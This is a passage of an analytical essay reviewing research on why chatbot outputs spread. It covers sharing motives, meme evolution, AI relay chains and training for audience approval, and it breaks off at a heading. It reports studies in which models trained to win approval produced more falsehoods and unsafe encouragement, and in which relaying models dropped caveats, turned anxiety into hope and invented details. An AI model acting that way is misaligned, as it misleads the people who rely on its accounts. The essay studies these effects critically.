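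When versions of a story differ in only one detail, researchers also have to decide what to count. Acerbi's main analysis counted every fact in the story, assuming that an arresting detail makes the whole story more attractive. When Acerbi counted only the detail that differed, negative content still had an advantage, but disgust now had one too and threat no longer did. People may well remember the contaminated toilets and forget the name of the hospital. For a chatbot's answer, the first method would measure whether an alarming sentence helps the rest of the answer survive, and the second would measure whether the alarming sentence itself survives.

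Participants also only said whether they would share something, although Acerbi cites research by Mosleh and colleagues in which stated willingness to share political news correlated with actual sharing on Twitter.

### Choosing for an audience

Other researchers have found people even less inclined to pass on bad news. *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference...* (van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues, 2018) reports six online studies that asked Americans which short stories they would pass on. In the first two, participants more often chose positive, calm stories than negative, stirring ones about threats and social interactions. This conflicts with Acerbi's result for negative content, but Acerbi's study included no positive stories, so it could not have detected a preference for them.

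Participants were also more willing to send stories that evoked disgust, fear, anger or sadness to friends than to strangers or people they disliked. One explanation is that people share upsetting stories to win support from those close to them, but only two of the four relevant studies favoured it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues concluded that none of the major theories of social transmission, including those based on sharers' goals, easily accounts for their findings.

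An audience can also affect retelling. Stubbersfield and colleagues studied moral content by writing two versions of each story. In one story, Nigel finds that his bicycle has a flat tyre. Somebody slashed it on purpose in the moral version, and a thorn punctured it in the other. Forty people retold such stories in ten chains of four, and 36 more did so in a second experiment with twelve chains of three. In both experiments, more of a story survived if it was rated higher for moral goodness.

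The most useful evidence about motive comes from a supplementary study in which people recalled the same material individually and morally good content had no advantage. In the chains, participants knew someone else would read what they wrote, so Stubbersfield and colleagues propose a "transmitter bias", in which people took more care over virtuous stories because these made a good impression on the next reader or helped to form a bond. The inference is reasonable, but they drew it by comparing separate studies rather than by varying the audience within one.

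In the first experiment, stories of anger and disgust survived better than stories of gratitude or elevation (the warm feeling of watching someone do good), so pleasant stories did not simply beat unpleasant ones. The statistical model estimated the effect of goodness while holding each story's main emotion constant. The second experiment also measured arousal through the electrical conductance of participants' palms. More arousing stories survived less well, but the standard error (0.66) was nearly as large as the estimate (−0.70), so this is weak evidence against the idea that arousal helps stories spread.

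Field data show a gap between the news people read and the news they share. *The Social News Gap* (Bright, 2016) compared the two for articles on the BBC's website. By Acerbi's account, accidents and disasters were the most-read category, while social welfare and science and technology were the most shared. Reading and sharing had a small negative correlation across categories. Bright also found that editors could increase sharing of most kinds of news by signalling that a story was important, but not of news about crime and disasters.

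Bright points out that readership still drives sharing in general, since an article that nobody opens will collect few shares. The gap between reading and sharing appears when we compare kinds of news. We would expect this if people read about a motorway pile-up out of curiosity and share an article on child poverty to show that they care. However, Bright's data did not record motives. Somebody might also share an article about housing benefit because a friend needs the information, or not share news of a disaster because everyone has already heard about it.

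### What posters have to gain

In 2026, Acerbi turned findings like these into a general argument called "cultural ecology". Baumard and André treat cultural behaviour as strategies that people use to get what they want in their particular surroundings, and Acerbi applies this approach to social media. Researchers in cultural evolution have mostly studied what catches receivers' attention and stays in their memory. Acerbi starts instead from producers, meaning anyone who writes, reposts or even likes something, and asks what they get out of it.

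Warnings spread widely, perhaps because readers notice and remember them, or because posting a warning makes a person look alert and competent. The second explanation fits Boyer and Parren's finding that people judge sources who mention dangers more competent. Both explanations may be true, but they lead to different predictions about a warning that is frightening and already familiar. Readers may still find it gripping, but the tenth person to post it gains little credit for vigilance.

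Acerbi discusses several goals that sharers have, without claiming that the list is complete. People share to build a reputation, which can mean looking competent, trustworthy or watchful, but also looking funny. They also share to build coalitions by showing which side they are on, and they often write moral or political posts for this reason rather than as a serious attempt to persuade anyone. On this reading, moral-emotional words are linked to retweets partly because posters want to be noticed by their allies, and not only because readers find such words hard to resist.

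The third kind of goal is joining in. People fill in a meme template or use the same sound clip as everyone else on TikTok because taking part is pleasant and requires almost no effort. The content doesn't have to be informative or even interesting. Acerbi cites Berriche and Altay (2020), who found that Facebook users engaged more with phatic posts, which mainly maintain social contact, than with health misinformation.

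Something can also fail to spread because of producers' choices rather than the audience's. Women's research papers get less attention on social media than men's. Acerbi cites Peng and colleagues (2025), who found that women are much less likely than men to promote their own papers, even after allowing for status and productivity. People's choices about what to share probably affect what we know about chatbots too. People ask chatbots about illness, debts and failing marriages, and the answers may be emotional and memorable, but few people have anything to gain by publishing them.

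### Platforms as niches

If people post to reach a goal, the same post can be worth making on one platform and not on another. Acerbi therefore treats platforms as separate niches, like the different habitats of plants and animals. On Facebook, a person's family, old classmates and colleagues may all see the same post, which encourages caution. LinkedIn users are posting for possible employers, so they have reason to display expertise. TikTok recommends videos largely based on how viewers first react, so an unknown account can reach a huge audience. TikTok's editing tools also encourage users to rework other people's clips.

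What spreads also varies between audiences on the same platform. On X, formerly Twitter, moralised and partisan posts do well among political users. But Bonacchi, Krzyzanska and Acerbi (2025) found that among archaeologists there, positive posts and posts about professional achievements did better than negative or confrontational ones. Both groups used the same software, so the difference presumably came from what each audience rewarded.

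The best evidence that content adapts to a niche predates the share button. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) traced 4,087 text memes on Facebook, with more than 460 million copies between them. One was the health care slogan Acerbi cites, that nobody should die because they cannot afford care. Acerbi's figure of 11 altered copies in 100 describes this slogan, not memes in general.

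Adamic and colleagues then compared the average politics of the people who posted each version, using a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The health care version averaged −0.87. A version saying that nobody should go without a beer because they cannot afford one averaged 0.22, and one saying that nobody should go broke because the government taxes and spends averaged 0.97. By changing a few words, users turned a liberal slogan into a conservative one, which spread among people who had no reason to post the original.

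People also joined in by parodying the slogan. Almost 62,000 users posted a version that had nothing to do with health care, and 93 per cent of them had at least one friend who had already posted the serious version. A parody works only if its audience knows the original. The few memes that people altered in more than half of all copies were mostly games with instructions to change the text, for instance by adding the birth weights of the user's children.

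Some phrases seemed to help a text spread by offering the poster a small reward. Within the same meme, versions containing "paste if you agree" had on average 2.84 times as many copies as versions without it. Versions claiming that most readers won't repost the text but a better sort of person will averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. These are correlations, and part of the advantage may come from asking people to repost.

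Much of what Adamic and colleagues observed needs no goals at all. They compared the data with a Yule process, a model in which every existing copy is equally likely to produce another and a fixed share μ of new copies contain a change. Popularity still becomes very unequal, because a version that gets ahead early has more copies from which to grow. For large y, the probability that a version has at least y copies is proportional to

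y^−(1 + r), where r = μ / (1 − μ)

With μ at 0.11, r is about 0.12, so versions with ten times as many copies are about thirteen times as rare. Most memes fitted this model closely, which suggests that most alterations made little difference to how well a text spread. So if a few chatbot screenshots became very popular while thousands were ignored, that alone would not show that people preferred the content of the popular ones or gained anything by posting them. A meme's total number of copies also had almost no correlation with its rate of alteration, so faithful copying did not make a meme successful either.

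### Why somebody would post a chatbot's answer

On this view, a chatbot screenshot should spread when posting it benefits the poster. A question that tricks the chatbot into a silly mistake makes its author look clever. A dangerous answer about mixing cleaning products makes the poster look vigilant, and an answer that seems to insult a political party lets that party's supporters show their loyalty. An accurate, useful and well-written answer about descaling a kettle usually offers the poster none of these benefits.

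In one of their studies, van Leeuwen and colleagues found that people preferred to pass on stories they had modified themselves. A chatbot's answer is partly the work of the person who wrote the prompt, so users should also be keener to post answers they coaxed out of it than equally good answers to a plain question. This could make unusual behaviour look much more common than it is, because people who put effort into provoking a chatbot have a reason to show the result.

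Joint activities would spread differently. Suppose thousands of people ask a chatbot to describe them as a kitchen appliance and post the replies. Every reply is different, and few are worth reading by themselves. People copy the prompt, much as Facebook users once copied the instruction to post their place of birth. A researcher who counted reposts of individual replies would miss this copying.

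The view's most distinctive prediction is that the same output will spread more in some communities than in others. If a chatbot declines to write a poem praising a senator, the senator's supporters might post the refusal as proof of political bias. Opponents might post it with approval, or ignore it because it helps the other side, and members of a programming forum would have little reason to share it. Posters can adapt the caption to their community while the screenshot stays the same.

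Small differences in motive can decide whether something spreads at all. Suppose each repost reaches 20 new people. If 10 per cent of supporters who see the screenshot repost it, each repost leads to 20 × 0.10 = 2 more, and one post leads to 32 reposts in the fifth round. If only 2 per cent of programmers repost it, each repost leads to 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 more, and it soon stops spreading. If the two communities are the same size, an analyst who combined them would find that 6 per cent of viewers repost it, or 1.2 new reposts for each old one, and would wrongly predict slow growth in both.

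The predictions for alarming content therefore differ from those of the first view. A report that an AI agent deleted a company's files should spread well among people who distrust AI or want to look careful about security, but poorly among the agent's enthusiastic users, even if they remember it just as well. A tendency to remember bad news cannot explain that difference by itself.

### Everyone needs attention

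A strong reply to this view, which Acerbi largely accepts, is that readers' content biases still limit what people post. A post can't make its author look clever or win allies unless somebody notices it, so posters have to offer what readers notice. Acerbi calls attention a "meta-goal" because producers need it whatever else they want. Platforms also display views, likes and shares within minutes, and Lindström and colleagues (2021) found that people adjust how they post in response to such rewards.

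This would explain why negative content often does well among people with quite different aims. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, combined 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites with about 579 million posts on Facebook and Twitter. Users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. This can be consistent with the BBC data, in which people shared relatively few stories about accidents and violent crime, because an article's tone is separate from its topic. An article on social welfare can be very negative, and sharing it may show concern in a way that sharing a story about a car crash does not. The size of the effect also differed between news sites and between platforms, as we would expect if niches matter.

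Attention should matter most to people who earn money from it. Acerbi expects producers who rely on advertising to seek broad reach and give little weight to any one group's norms, while those who rely on subscribers must please a particular audience. If that is right, the first view should predict fairly well what an account posts when it shares AI-made images for advertising money, but much less well what a doctor shares with other doctors.

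In studies that report the figure, models that predict engagement from a post's content typically explain only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation, and some explain far less. Acerbi takes this as a sign that different users succeed in different ways. But users' goals and niches can't account for all of the remaining variation, because some of it must come from timing, follower counts and the luck that makes a few copies spread much further than the rest in a Yule process.

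Another weakness of the view is that its supporters can find a motive for almost any successful post afterwards. They could say that people shared a frightening answer to look vigilant, or a soothing one to look kind. A fair test would measure what members of several communities admire, use that to predict how each community will rank the same set of chatbot answers, and only then post them. If the rankings came out much the same everywhere, with the alarming and funny answers on top, content biases would be the better explanation. The results would support the goals view only if the rankings differed between communities in the way the measurements predicted.

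## The case that AI systems mute what they pass on

People often see a later version of what an AI system first wrote, though both views so far assume they see the original. For example, one model may write a report, a second may condense it for an email, and a third may cut the email to a line on a phone screen. On the third view, these AI intermediaries shift everything they pass on towards a calm, moderately confident tone, turning a furious complaint into "a customer expressed frustration" and a wild guess into a sober estimate. If that is right, people's taste for alarming or emotional content matters less than the first view predicts.

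The view applies to news digests, email summaries and anything else that a model rewords, but not to reposted screenshots, which don't pass through a model.

### A telephone game without people

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) played the telephone game with copies of one model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran 100 separate chains for each starting text. Each chain had 100 steps, and they told every copy to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". At the end of each chain, the model rewrote the last message for a human reader.

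They describe each step as

s′ ~ T(s | C)

where s is the text the model receives, C is the instruction, T is the model and s′ is the new text. The sign ~ means that s′ is a random draw from all the texts the model might write in reply to s and C. The model and the instruction stay the same throughout, so if 100 chains drift in the same direction, the drift comes from that model following that instruction.

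The instruction looks neutral, but it asks for the important parts, which invites the model to leave something out.

### What remained of a news story

The first starting text was an invented 195-word news story about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three public libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in it. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 remained, or about a third, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The story shrank to about 50 words. Rewriting it for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

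Some kinds of detail lasted much longer than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money usually did too. Dates and people's names disappeared gradually, while percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared almost at once. Half of the hedges were gone after a single relay. Ghafouri and Ferrara call the result "certainty inflation", because the claim often outlasts the words that qualified it.

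That finding rests on very little text. The researchers counted only two phrases in the story as hedges, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", and the second reports a mayor's worries more than it marks a claim as uncertain. Counting the original phrases also misses any new hedges the model puts in their place. One relayed version, which the researchers later showed to readers, warns of "potential budget overruns of up to 40%", so it still sounds uncertain.

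The more serious loss in that version is the source of the warning. In the original, a councilman who voted against the project predicted overruns and pointed to a parks project that had gone 40 per cent over budget in 2019. The relayed version leaves out both the councilman and the parks project, so readers can't tell that what looks like an official estimate of the library project's risks was one opponent's comparison. It also gives the start of work as January 2024, although the original gives no year. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model mostly deletes information instead of replacing it, which fits the shrinking word count, but in this chain it both deleted and replaced information.

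### Ten degrees of confidence

The second study tested certainty more directly. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about whether artificial sweeteners help people control their weight, and scored every text for assertiveness from 0 to 10. The most hedged text called the connection speculative and tentative, while the most assertive called weight loss a biological certainty and doubters deluded.

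The ten texts' scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest fell from 4.81 points to 0.60, and the variance between texts fell by 98.5 per cent. The four most hedged texts gained between 0.51 and 1.78 points, while the five most assertive lost between 1.29 and 2.60.

This result is compatible with the first study, in which relaying removed hedges, because the model removes intensifiers too. That is why the confident texts ended up sounding much less certain. One original said that sweeteners were "undeniably the superior substitutes for sugar" and that their effect on weight was an irrefutable fact. After the relays, it said that people use sweeteners to help them reduce calories and manage their weight. The model had removed "undeniably" and "irrefutable" just as it removed "perhaps" and "conceivably" elsewhere. Hedges and intensifiers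 are both easy to cut without changing the topic. Cutting a hedge makes a text more assertive and cutting an intensifier makes it less so, so both cuts bring the text closer to a plain statement.

The model also adds mild hedges of its own. In one text, it replaced the original hedges with two standard ones, writing that recent research "suggests" sweeteners "may not be as effective as many hope". A researcher who counted surviving hedges would therefore find a heavy loss, even though scoring the whole text would show only a modest rise in confidence.

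Ghafouri and Ferrara also argue that the model penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution, because the three most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average and the two most hedged gained 1.70. But the assertive texts started further from 4.4, the score that texts move towards. The highest started 2.8 points above it and the lowest 2.0 points below. If the largest fall (2.60 points) and the largest rise (1.78 points) belong to those two texts, the assertive one covered 93 per cent of the distance and the hedged one 89 per cent, so the effect is about equally strong in both directions. Any bias towards caution is in the final scores, which are slightly below the middle of the scale.

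The relayed texts shared a tone but still differed in their message. The relayed version of the hedged text casts doubt on sweeteners, while that of the boastful text presents them as a normal aid to losing weight. The hedged original also included speculation that people's preferences might shift elsewhere, which the relays turned into a statement that people typically cancel out the saved calories by eating more later in the day. A single claim can therefore become much more certain while the text around it stays moderate.

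People also lose caveats when they retell things, but making confident claims more tentative and tentative claims more confident creates a separate problem for calibrated content. Suppose a source is 95 per cent sure that a bridge is safe and 60 per cent sure that the road beyond it is open, and words each claim accordingly. If an intermediary gives both claims the same moderate tone, the reader will be too doubtful about the bridge and too confident about the road.

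### Disagreement turned into a list

Something similar happened to a text that set out three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data. A keyword check found that an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives survived 100 relays. Every original version said that each approach involved trade-offs, but only 59 per cent of the final versions did. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" and instructions such as "ensure" and "prioritize" became more common. The texts remained mostly neutral, however. An AI judge's average rating for advocacy, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only from 1.04 to 1.88.

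So an argument between people tends to become a set of factors to weigh. This also mutes the content because it leaves out the people who disagree, which would remove much of the social information that human retellers remember so well.

Another study fits the third view less well. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote texts on housing and on controversial campus speakers, each containing two arguments that earlier research suggested people find strong and two that they find weak. An AI judge agreed with this ranking. After 100 relays, 25 per cent of the key phrases from the strong arguments survived, compared with 14 per cent from the weak ones. The difference mostly disappeared when each argument was relayed on its own. Political direction made almost no difference, as 19 per cent of key phrases survived from arguments for a policy and 20 per cent from arguments against.

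In the campus text, the argument about violence and physical safety kept 29 per cent of its key phrases, compared with 27 per cent for the free speech argument and 15 per cent for the argument about the university's reputation. A model can therefore keep the mention of a threat while describing it in a flat tone, which is easy to overlook when measuring only tone.

### Feelings reported instead of expressed

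The last pair of studies used social media posts by someone who is leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle. The first used five versions of the same news, written with increasing excitement, from a flat announcement to one that began "I'M SHAKING". An AI judge scored their emotional intensity on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (overwhelming).

| Original post | Score at the start | Score after 100 relays | Points lost | Share of the emotion lost |
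|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low intensity | 2.30 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 95% |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 62% |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 | 0.85 | 28% |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 | 3.55 | 88% |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 | 3.10 | 54% |

The two most intense posts lost the most points, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relaying suppresses extreme emotion in particular. The pattern is less consistent in the last column, which divides the points lost by each post's starting distance above 1. The flattest post lost nearly all of the little emotion it had, and the second most intense post ended up calmer than one that began with only mild feeling. Emotion clearly declined overall, but with a single post at each level, peculiarities of wording may explain some of these differences, so it is unclear exactly how the loss depends on a post's starting intensity.

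The relayed version of the most excited post mutes the emotions by describing them instead of expressing them. In it, "the user" is moving to Seattle and feels a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety.

In the other study, the posts conveyed five emotions. After the relays, an AI judge chose each text's main emotion, and Ghafouri and Ferrara counted how often it matched the original.

| Original emotion | Match after 100 relays | Match after one rewrite for a human reader |
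|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety barely changed over 100 relays between machines, but most of it disappeared in a single step when the model wrote for a person. After that step, 55 per cent of the anxious posts counted as hopeful. Angry posts changed this way less often, and joy was stable.

The judge had to pick one of five emotions, with no "neutral" option. A calm note about a new job might count as hopeful simply because no other label fits, so the percentages probably overstate how much hope the model added. But the forced choice can't explain the whole effect. The judge also rated each text from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), with 4 as neutral, and the anxious posts averaged a mildly positive 5.14 after the rewrite.

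Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that training a model to be helpful leads it to present bad feelings more positively when it addresses a person. That is plausible, but they did not compare models with different training. The model may also have treated the human reader as someone who needed comforting.

If anything like this happened to real messages, it could easily outweigh the human biases described earlier. If only 27 of 100 anxious messages stay anxious, people would have to be about 3.7 times (100 / 27) as likely to spread each one to make up for the loss. A ten per cent advantage at each of three stages, reading, remembering and passing on, would make them only 1.33 times as likely.

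### How people responded to the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each of the five kinds of content. Some read the original texts, and others read versions that had gone through 100 relays and the final rewrite. People who read the original library story answered 81 per cent of factual questions correctly, while those who read the relayed version answered 42 per cent correctly. Almost nobody who read the relayed version knew how many jobs the project would create, because that version did not mention it. These readers noticed that they had less information, but they supported the project about as much as the first group did.

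For the other texts, people rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Text | Statement | Original | Relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeteners, hedged | The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| | The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 |
| | I would share this | 3.19 | 4.20 |
| Sweeteners, assertive | The author is credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| | The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.65 | 4.41 |
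| | I would share this | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Data privacy | It presents several perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Campus speaker | It presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Job news, calm | It feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| | I would like or react to this | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| | I would share this | 2.20 | 2.80 |
| Job news, excited | It feels genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |
| | I would like or react to this | 4.40 | 3.27 |
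| | I would share this | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| | It will stick with me | 3.98 | 2.74 |

These results complicate the third view, which predicts that muted content spreads less. People were more willing to share the relayed version of three texts and equally willing to share that of the fourth. But they were less inclined to react to the relayed job posts, and less likely to expect the relayed version of the excited post to stay with them. Muting may therefore make a text less likely to be remembered and retold without making it less likely to be shared. A study that measured only engagement, which combines reactions and shares, could miss this difference.

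The comparisons are not entirely fair, however. The hedged sweetener text began by calling it "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and few people write like that. Readers may have preferred the relayed versions because they were normal prose. To test whether moderate confidence itself appeals to people, Ghafouri and Ferrara needed an original text that was well written and moderately confident. The relayed job posts describe a "user" in the third person, so readers were comparing a report of somebody's feelings with the person's own words. That alone could make the relayed posts seem less genuine. The relayed version of the calm post also included a search for housing near a light-rail line, which the original never mentioned.

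Readers also rated only one relayed version of each text. They might have liked the versions from the other 99 chains either more or less.

### Other models and other tasks

A broader study suggests that only some of this muting is common among models. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from three companies on 20 texts written by people, including news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. The models had to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Each combination of model, text and task had five chains of 50 steps, for 1,800 chains in all.

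They measured how strongly a chain pulls texts towards an attractor. For any property of a text, such as how positive it is, they fitted a straight line that predicts its value at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

end = I + s × start

I is the height of the line where the starting value is zero, and s is its slope. A chain that starts at the attractor would end there too, and setting the start and end values equal puts the attractor at I / (1 − s). They define the strength of the attractor as 1 − s, because every text ends at the same value if s is 0, and nothing changes if s is 1 and I is 0. The sweetener texts give a rough example. Their range shrank from 4.81 to 0.60, so s is about 0.60 / 4.81, or 0.12, and the strength is about 0.88. A text that starts two points from the attractor would end about a quarter of a point from it.

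Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. This supports the third view, since an insulting post will probably lose its insults after a few rewrites. But when the models only rephrased texts, the texts kept most of their original mix of positive and negative tone. The attractors were stronger when models took inspiration from a text and strongest when they continued it, and both looser tasks also produced more positive texts.

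Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. The shrinking library story therefore reflects a particular model and a request for the important parts, not a general rule. Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants. Fine-tuning strengthened the pull towards low toxicity but hardly moved the attractor for positivity, so it does not explain a positive tone in those two models, though newer models may differ. Perez and colleagues did not measure hedges or certainty.

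### Pictures that become stock photographs

Images also converge, but not on anything calm. Hintze, Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected a model that draws pictures from text to one that describes pictures. The first drew a scene, the second described it in no more than 50 words, the first drew a new picture from that description, and so on for 100 rounds. They ran this loop 700 times, starting from 100 deliberately varied prompts.

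In one run, the prompt described a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal as military action approached. The pictures went from a man who might be a politician to people reading in a library, and finally to a luxurious red room with no sign of the prime minister or the war. A picture can't easily show that a peace deal is fragile, so the next description was unlikely to mention it.

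The final images from all 700 runs fell into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palace interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call them "visual elevator music". The number 12 partly reflects their method, which puts every image into a group and uses a rule of thumb to set the number of groups. When they analysed runs with different amounts of randomness separately, they found 14 to 20 groups. They also tried 16 pairings of models, and the results again clustered around familiar scenes. How much the content changed at each step depended far more on which model described the images than on which model drew them.

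The researchers had told the describing model to use "vivid, artistic terms", and a lighthouse in a storm is dramatic. The loop lost what was specific about each scene but kept plenty of atmosphere. So an instruction to be vivid doesn't necessarily stop content from becoming generic, but the generic result need not be muted. An intermediary told to write exciting headlines might similarly turn every story into the same kind of shocking story.

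### Why ChatGPT kept the threats in 2023

These results seem hard to reconcile with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding that ChatGPT kept threats, gossip and bad news when it summarised stories. But Gemini 3.0 Flash is a much newer model, and its instructions were different. ChatGPT had to shorten a story, or help a friend who was thinking of buying a product, whereas Gemini had to pass the important parts to another AI agent. Chain length matters less than one might expect, because most of the change in both experiments came early.

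The studies also measured different things. The ChatGPT study counted which events remained, while Ghafouri and Ferrara mainly scored the tone of what remained, so both results can hold for the same summary. For example, if a frightened customer describes a sprained ankle, the summary "The strap may cause ankle injuries" keeps the threat but omits the fear. The relayed library story, a mild example, keeps the delays, the cost overruns and the 62 per cent public support, but leaves out the new jobs and the library director's enthusiasm.

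Another comparison of human and AI retelling, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, supports this explanation. Its 1,068 human raters judged the emotion of whole retellings, including anything the reteller had invented, and their ratings stayed stable. The researchers suggest that people and ChatGPT may both keep specific negative details while adding new material that maintains the overall level of emotion. That would explain why counting surviving details reveals a bias that rating the whole text does not. It also means that neither method alone can show whether an intermediary has made a story more or less alarming.

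### One model and one instruction

The main objection to the third view is that its best evidence comes from one model following one bland instruction. Many real intermediaries have a commercial purpose. A news app might prompt its model for a notification people will tap, and a marketing tool for a post people will share. Ghafouri and Ferrara acknowledge that results might differ with other models and prompts, but they expect the general pattern to hold.

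Their own results give some reason to doubt that expectation. When they changed one short instruction so that the message was for a human reader instead of an AI agent, the share of anxious posts that stayed anxious fell from 96 to 27 per cent. Other small changes to the wording might therefore preserve the anxiety or add to it.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) shows how much the survival of facts depends on the task. Zeng wrote work instructions that each contained 12 facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and had models relay them six times. The models had to pass on everything. With a strong model, at least 97.3 per cent of the facts survived in each of five message formats, and all of them survived in ordinary prose with an added request to keep every fact. With a much smaller model, between 61 and 82 per cent survived, depending on the format. Zeng concludes that heavy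 loss occurs only when the model is weak or the task involves changing the content.

The number of relays can't explain the contrast with the library story, because that story had lost half its hedges after one relay. The request for the important parts more likely explains it. But Zeng tested facts that a colleague would need to do a job, not doubt, anger or fear. We don't know whether a model that accurately passes on a deadline would pass on the sender's panic about it as accurately.

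Faithful relaying can also preserve errors. When Zeng replaced a correct name with a false one partway through chains that used the smaller model, the false name was still there three relays later in 83 to 100 per cent of them. An intermediary that preserves every hedge would presumably preserve a false alarm too.

None of these experiments told a model to win as many clicks or shares as possible. Acerbi and Stubbersfield had already proposed testing instructions to make a story funny or appealing to a particular audience. Until somebody does this with current models, and measures both tone and which details survive, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the third view, namely that a model given a bland request to pass on the important parts will often drop hedges, boasts and strong feelings. A company running a news digest can instruct the model to keep hedges, boasts and feelings,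 to include every fact, or to write whatever keeps people reading, and that choice may affect what readers see more than the model's default behavior does.

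## The case that training and market choice matter more than sharing

The fourth view is that developers' and customers' choices shape AI behaviour more than sharing does, because people can share only what a model produces. The developer picks the training text, decides which answers to reward and drops versions that test badly. These are bigger choices than the instructions a company later gives the model to run, say, a news digest. Customers then keep some of the finished products and abandon others.

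Suppose a chatbot insults its user in one answer out of 1,000, and its developer retrains it until it does so in one out of 100,000. People would then have to share each insult 100 times as often to keep the total number of shares the same. They might, because a rare answer is more surprising and a single screenshot can be copied a million times. The view that training and market choice matter more than sharing is therefore more convincing for personas and habits, which show up in ordinary conversations, than for single outputs.

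### Agents that users keep or replace

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue that agents (models that carry out tasks for people, such as booking a restaurant table) in everyday use will meet the three conditions for evolution, which are variation, transmission and selection. Agents vary because companies build them on different models and users give them different instructions. Behaviour passes from earlier models to later ones, or between agents when they interact. Selection occurs because users and developers favour the agents that do their jobs best.

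Their experiment is a simplified version of this process. Twelve copies of one model play a game in which a donor decides how much to give a partner, who receives double that amount. After 12 rounds the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. After ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done much better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had done better than groups of GPT-4o. The selection rule was the same for all three, so the model a developer supplies can strongly affect the results of later selection.

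Vallinder and Hughes compare the end of a generation to users switching agents or a company replacing a weak model. They observed neither in practice, so their claim about agents in everyday use is an argument rather than a measurement. The claim also depends on what customers can see. A customer will notice an agent that books the wrong table, but may never notice one that gives overconfident answers to difficult questions.

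### Training a model to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what models learn when they are trained to win an audience's approval. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using a different character description for each.

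The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. The second also taught it to predict what audience members thought of both versions. El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained original on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second method.

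| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

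Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the falsehoods were small. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, and one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

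El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which sound larger than absolute ones. For example, disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6 per cent, which is about three more posts in every hundred. In their summary, they also pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent.

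An audience preference for lies explains the results poorly. Qwen's sales pitches gained almost no wins, even though misleading pitches became about 40 per cent more common. Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation.

Simple arithmetic points the same way. If a share p of drafts contains a falsehood and the audience always picks a false draft when it sees one, then the share of false drafts among the winners is

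1 − (1 − p)²

For Qwen's posts, p was about 0.0166, so if the training drafts resembled the test ones, at most 3.3 per cent of the winning drafts were false. After training, 4.79 per cent of the model's posts were false. The model probably learned a more specific or dramatic style that leads to more errors, rather than falsehoods the audience had picked out. El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on randomly chosen drafts, so some of the increase may also come from the extra training itself.

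They tested the product descriptions on real people, who saw pairs from Llama and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to its success rate with the simulated audience. They did not test campaign statements or social media posts this way, so the "engagement" gain reflects only a simulated audience's preference between two posts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

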